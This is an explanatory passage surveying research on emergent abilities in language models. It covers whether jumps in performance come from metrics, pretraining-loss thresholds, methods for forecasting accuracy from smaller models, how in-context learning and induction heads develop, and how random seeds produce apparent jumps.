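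Larger collections of models also provide evidence against sharp jumps. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed the public scores of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found continuous, sometimes wavy curves with no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But pooling models with different architectures and training data could hide jumps that occur at a different size in each family, and even runs that differ only in their random seed can vary widely near a threshold.

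### Thresholds in the loss

Plotting performance against pretraining loss instead of model size poses a stronger challenge to the metric explanation. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks, in some cases at many points during training. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

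On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were two sets of exam questions and two sets of math word problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then rose gradually. The exam questions are multiple-choice, so Du and colleagues rescored them with two continuous metrics. The probability the models assigned to the right answer still began to rise only at that threshold.

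The Brier score did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues explained that the models were not getting better at answering the questions. With four options, someone who ignores the question and gives each option a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, where lower is better. Before the threshold, the models did no better than this. A model that starts out confident in wrong answers can improve its score just by becoming less confident. Some of the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA may have the same cause. Comparing them with the score for uniform guessing would show whether they do.

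Wei and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on three multiple-choice tasks. As models grew, the average log probabilities of the right and wrong options rose together, and they separated only around the scale at which accuracy began to rise sharply. The loss on the right answer can therefore improve before a model gets any better at distinguishing it from the wrong ones, so the same task can have both a smooth loss curve and a real threshold.

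Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve, with performance rising gradually after the threshold. They rescored only two of the four benchmarks, and the figure of 2.2 does not apply to models that are trained on different text or divide text into tokens differently. Still, more recent work broadly supports their findings. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the literature that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it. It also cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they reach the same loss, even if those capabilities are hard to predict.

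### Suddenness and origin

None of this casts doubt on whether the abilities exist. The largest GPT-3 model gets most three-digit additions right, however the smaller models are scored.

The shape of the curve is also poor evidence of whether training rewarded an ability. Even if the training text is full of worked sums and every improvement in predicting their digits lowers the loss, exact-match accuracy on long sums could still jump. Conversely, a skill that no text demonstrated could improve smoothly if it grew out of another skill that was improving smoothly. Wei and colleagues called few-shot tasks unpredictable partly because pretraining does not explicitly include them. A scaling curve cannot show whether pretraining includes a task, so checking this requires a search of the training data, like the one that found translation pairs in PaLM's.

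The word "emergent" makes these questions easy to confuse. Berti and colleagues note that people also use it for any capability that develops implicitly during next-token prediction, whether or not it appears suddenly. They also report a stricter usage from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who would require evidence of a simplified internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. An accuracy curve of any shape would not be enough to establish emergence by that standard.

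### Predicting performance from smaller models

Performance that fits a smooth curve after a large model is trained may not have been predictable beforehand. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had suggested that continuous metrics would probably make forecasting easier. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues later found that such metrics are often not enough, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each step from a model's raw probabilities to its final score.

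Researchers measured how closely a model's score on each question tracked the amount of computation used in training. On a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. When they instead divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of all the available options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. It fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

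Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 among three others. If each gets 0.2, the model answers correctly, but if one gets all 0.6, it answers incorrectly. A forecast therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option as well, and these probabilities fluctuate as models grow. The Brier score also depends on them, so using it did not make performance predictable again.

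How often forecasting works depends on the tasks and on what counts as success. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the rest, performance was too noisy, showed no trend, got worse, reversed direction or rose abruptly. The results also depended on the experimental setup. On one test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one group of models but followed a clean trend in another. The 39% includes only trends that become a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a more flexible method might do better.

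Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful with a direct formula:

−log(accuracy) = A / Cᵅ

where C is the computation used in training, and A and α are positive numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted accuracy so that guessing scored zero. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy on 12 benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times more computation than those used for fitting. The average error was 2 percentage points, though it reached 5.6 on grade-school mathematics.

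This formula has the same form as the exact-match argument. If accuracy is pᴸ and the loss per token is a power law, then −log(accuracy) is L times that loss, which is also a power law. Many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and another formula fitted almost as well, so the good fit does not confirm the argument, but it does suggest that S-shaped accuracy curves can be predictable. However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so they could predict how an ability would grow once it had appeared, but not when an ability missing from every small model would appear.

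A forecaster can also learn the shape of the curves from data instead of choosing a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, addressed the harder case, in which the small models score near zero. They made each problem easier by giving the model help, such as part of a worked solution, and measured accuracy at many levels of help. Even weak models then scored above zero, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. They fitted a single S-shaped curve with a floor to

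β₁ × C + β₂ × H + β₃

where C is now the logarithm of training computation, H is the amount of help, and the three β values are fitted constants. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for a larger model working without help.

Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the accuracy of a large model from the scores of small models that were given hints. The small models were trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and the large one with 1,000 times as many. In the main test, the hints came from a stronger model that had the solution in its prompt and influenced the small model's choice of each token. The large model solved 25.9% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of this. A standard curve fitted to the same small models, without the hinted scores, was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, simpler hints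 that needed no stronger model also helped, and hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is good evidence that an ability can be predictable even when small models seem to lack it entirely. It weakens the inference that Wei and colleagues drew from flat curves, because the small models' aided scores contained enough information for a forecast even though their unaided scores did not. However, the forecasts were retrospective, and the method needs either worked solutions or a model that can already do the task when shown the solution. It also needs a test for the ability in question, so nobody could have used it to forecast that GPT-3 would make websites in JavaScript without first thinking to test for that.

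## What controlled training experiments show

Researchers who train a model can change the data, the architecture or the random seed while keeping everything else the same. They can then test whether a feature of the training data causes an ability, and whether a jump in performance would happen again in an otherwise identical run. The translation experiments on versions of PaLM with up to 8 billion parameters were unusually large. Because training is expensive, most researchers use much smaller models and often artificial tasks.

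### Data that leads to in-context learning

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for the features of training data that lead a model to learn from its prompt. They used images of handwritten characters instead of text. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights. In some sequences, which they called bursty, the ninth image's character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead find the character in the sequence and copy its label.

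The test for in-context learning used characters that were absent from training and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1, so the model could find the answer only in the prompt. The test for memorisation used characters from training that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

In-context learning developed only when the data had both bursts and a large number of classes (here, characters), each of them rare. Adding bursty sequences or increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 strengthened in-context learning and weakened memorisation. This may be because bursts make the prompt useful and rarity slows memorisation. Ordinary text has both properties. For example, an unusual surname may occur 20 times in one article and not at all in the next thousand.

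Language models also memorise a great deal, whereas most of the models in these experiments did only one or the other. They did both when some classes were much more common than others, with frequencies that followed Zipf's law:

frequency of the class ranked r ∝ 1/rᵃ

When the exponent a was 0, all classes were equally common, and the models learned from the prompt but did not memorise classes. When a was 1, the tenth most common class appeared a tenth as often as the most common one. The models then memorised the ten most common classes and could still learn new ones from the prompt. In-context learning declined at higher values of a. Word frequencies in natural languages have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues warned that the best value may depend on how the model is trained.

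All of these models were transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3. Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a running summary. The recurrent networks never did better than chance at in-context learning, even with the same number of parameters as the transformers and a thorough search for good training settings.

In-context learning was an adaptation in these experiments by Gould and Vrba's criterion, because the bursty sequences rewarded looking up a label in the prompt. But the training data never included the exact test task, in which an unfamiliar character has a label that applies only to that sequence.

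### Models trained on DNA

Bursts and rare items also occur outside language, so in-context learning might arise in models trained on other kinds of data. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Evo2, a family of models that predict the next nucleotide in DNA. They tested finished models rather than training their own. They wrote 100 rules for turning one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit. In each prompt, two randomly chosen nucleotides stood for 0 and 1, and a third separated the solved examples.

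Each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. With 128 examples, the Evo2 models with 7 and 40 billion parameters exceeded 40%. A baseline that always gave the most common answer in the prompt scored lower and did not improve with more examples. The 128 examples covered half of the 256 possible strings but never included the one in the question.

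The largest Qwen3 language model in the study, with 14 billion parameters, reached nearly 35% when digits replaced the nucleotides. The format was much less familiar to Qwen3, so this comparison does not show that Evo2 is better at in-context learning. Qwen3 copied a string unchanged only 12.5% of the time in this format, although it does so easily when the prompt has arrows and line breaks. Breslow and colleagues therefore treat their result as proof that in-context learning exists in Evo2, and leave a broader comparison to future work.

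The result shows that a model can acquire in-context learning without training on human language. It is compatible with the explanation that in-context learning comes from bursts and rare items in the training data, because DNA also contains repeated patterns, and Breslow and colleagues did not retrain Evo2 without them. Evo2 combines attention with another kind of layer, so in-context learning doesn't require a pure transformer either.

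### How induction heads work

The attention heads that copy earlier patterns are called induction heads. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, then other text, then A again. An induction head makes B a more likely continuation, in three steps:

1. When the model processes B, a head in an earlier layer looks at the previous token and records at B's position that B came after A.
2. When the model reaches the second A, the induction head, in a later layer, searches for a position marked as coming after A, and finds B.
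3. The induction head copies B's identity forward, which raises the probability that the model gives to B as the next token.

The procedure works for any A and B, even if they never occurred together in training. It needs at least two layers in a standard transformer because the induction head uses the earlier head's output.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context. In models with more than one layer, this measure rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed almost constant. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer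 models formed no induction heads, and their in-context learning barely improved.

The changes in individual predictions also fit this explanation. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearance. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that a single head could use information about both a token and the one before it, which makes induction possible in one layer. One-layer models now showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. When they disabled induction heads in small models that consisted only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared.

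Olsson and colleagues had no such tests for their largest models, where the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so they could time the changes less precisely. Another development, such as learning to combine information across layers, might have produced both the induction heads and other kinds of in-context learning. They presented their broader hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, as plausible but unproven.

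### Few-shot learning without much copying

Many task-encoding heads had begun as induction heads, but no head had changed from task-encoding to induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore speculated that learning to copy makes it easier to learn the more complex mechanism behind few-shot learning. If so, few-shot learning might be a byproduct of rewarding models for copying.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested how much few-shot learning depends on rewarding a model for predicting repeated text. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the passage, which was 31.7% of all tokens. These tokens stayed in the model's input, but training did not reward the model for predicting them.

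After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model completed repeated strings of random tokens with 93.7% accuracy and the altered model with 13.3%. A control model that left out the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so having less training signal did not cause the altered model's low accuracy. The altered model also formed far fewer strong induction heads and did not show the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues had described.

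The altered model still developed few-shot learning. Şahin and colleagues used 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after five examples with other countries. The altered model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 20.6%. In some of these tasks, the right answer could also be the answer to one of the examples. When the researchers excluded examples that shared the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, which suggests that the ordinary model had partly relied on copying.

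A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. The experiment did not eliminate copying, and accuracy was low on some tasks in both models, so a small amount of copying might still help few-shot learning develop. But the experiment is strong evidence that few-shot learning does not need many induction heads to form abruptly. Therefore, even if some heads played a role earlier in training, that is not enough to show that the later ability depended on that role.

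### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues noticed that some of their models relied on the prompt early in training and on memorised labels later. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer transformer and shorter sequences of labelled characters. In one test they swapped the labels in the prompt. If training had paired character X with 24 and Y with 25, the prompt paired X with 25 and Y with 24. A model that follows the prompt answers 25 for X, and one that relies on memorised labels answers 24. The transformer followed the prompt at first, then gradually switched to the memorised labels as training continued.

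With the later strategy, the model remembered which label belonged to a character, but could reliably give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt.

Singh and colleagues found that both strategies used the same second-layer heads. The switch happened in the first layer, where heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. To test whether the shared heads helped in-context learning develop, they trained a model on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, which only in-context learning could solve. Progress stalled for a long time, but the model learned quickly when they gave it the second layer and output weights of a fully trained model that had ended up relying on remembered labels.

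In-context learning lowered the loss, so it was more than a side effect. But it developed quickly partly because its components were also useful for a different strategy. Singh and colleagues made it last by changing the data. Normally, the prompt contained a different drawing of the character the model was asked about. When it contained the same drawing, which makes matching easier, in-context learning did not fade. The change also worked in a 12-layer transformer.

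Other explanations of fading don't depend on these heads. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes an account in which the prompt is a more accurate guide to rare classes than memory until the model has seen enough examples. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), a model on its way to memorising its training tasks generalises first because a general solution can roughly approximate a memorised one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports fading even in a one-layer model that never forms induction heads, so the overlap between strategies cannot explain every case. In one task in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), the order was reversed, and the model relied on its weights first and on the prompt later.

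These experiments used artificial tasks, and large language models can still learn in context at the end of pretraining. However, *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that models can gain and then lose linguistic rules within a single pretraining run, even though the training text still contains evidence for them. Tests of a finished model can therefore miss abilities it had earlier.

### Chance and apparent jumps

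Studies of scaling usually train one model of each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from that of the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers, with models of the same size differing only in their seeds. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models solving most of the 40-digit sums and others almost none.

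Suppose every successful run scores 90% and every failed run scores 0%. A gradual change in the chance of success can then look like a jump.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average accuracy over many runs | Most common accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| Second | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but a researcher who trains one model of each size sees only scores of 0% or 90%. The four results have a 54% chance of jumping once from 0% to 90% and staying there, and the model size at which they jump depends on the seeds. In the addition experiment, the most common accuracy rose sharply at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

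The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues instead measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities, so exact-match scoring did not create them. They also found a real threshold in the number of layers. Models with a single layer never succeeded on the longer sums, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that threshold, so performance in a single series of models can jump at a size much larger than the minimum the task requires.

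Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then continued training on mixtures of news and multiple-choice exam questions, using 80 different random replacements for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, their scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model did so consistently at 10%. The clusters also appeared in the loss on the exam answers, but not in the ordinary pretraining loss.

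A model that scored near zero had failed to produce a valid answer option. The jump in scores therefore mostly reflects whether the models learned the test's format rather than how much they knew about the subjects.

Language models trained on the same data with the same objective can learn different rules. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one based on word order. With one mixture of training sentences, most six-layer models applied the correct rule to new sentences every time, while some never did.

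### Sudden changes within a training run

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training. It uses checkpoints of the Pythia language models in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The tasks include repeating a string, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. An ability counts as present once the model gives the correct next token the highest probability.

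The probability of the correct token often stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The timing varied with the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, while all ten models at each of the 160 and 410 million parameter sizes did. Larger models also learned earlier on average.

These jumps coincided with changes in attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier token. Baherwani and colleagues recorded the patterns just after an ability appeared and inserted them into the preceding checkpoint, leaving its weights unchanged. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do much of the necessary processing, but its heads drew on the wrong tokens. The researchers chose the heads with the largest effect on each prompt. Because the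 preceding checkpoint was at most 1,000 training steps earlier, the test identifies what was missing just before the jump, but not how long the other components had been ready.

Experiments on artificial tasks support this explanation. In one, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows delayed learning, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the model's attention towards the relevant cells, it learned almost immediately.

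A model's performance can jump on single prompts even when its average score changes smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt per task because different examples of the same task became solvable at different times, so an average over many examples would hide some of the jumps.

A test can also combine skills that a model learns at different times. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained models to resume a series of numbers after an interruption. The models learned to continue the series from its first resumed item long before they learned to supply that first item. Checkpoints of the language model OLMo showed a similar gap between the first and second tokens of a translation. A model that can continue a translation but not begin it would score zero on a test that requires the whole answer.

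### What the experiments imply for the dispute over suddenness

These findings support the view that some abilities do appear suddenly, because individual models can change abruptly even when researchers use continuous measures. But they weaken the claim that an ability appears at a particular scale. Models of the same size can succeed or fail, and an ability's apparent threshold may depend on which seeds the developers used.

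These results also suggest that the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. It still explains many published curves, but a continuous metric does not remove a jump if separate runs fall into distinct clusters. Averaging over runs makes the curve smoother. A forecast for a single expensive model would therefore need to give both the probability that the run succeeds and the expected accuracy if it does.

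A small experiment can be enough to show that few-shot learning can develop without much copying, or that a gradual change in the chance of success can produce an apparent jump, but it doesn't show how often either happens in much larger models. The mechanisms may also change with size. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, with 70 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as disabling task-encoding heads, which was not true of the larger models.

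The effect of the seed may also differ on harder tasks. Baherwani and colleagues studied only elementary tasks, and all their larger models learned to repeat a string. Larger models might be equally reliable on harder tasks, or their results might vary most on tasks near the limit of their abilities. GPT-3's arithmetic scores don't show which is true, because the eight models were all different sizes. With another seed, the 13-billion-parameter model might have learned three-digit addition, or the largest model might have failed to.
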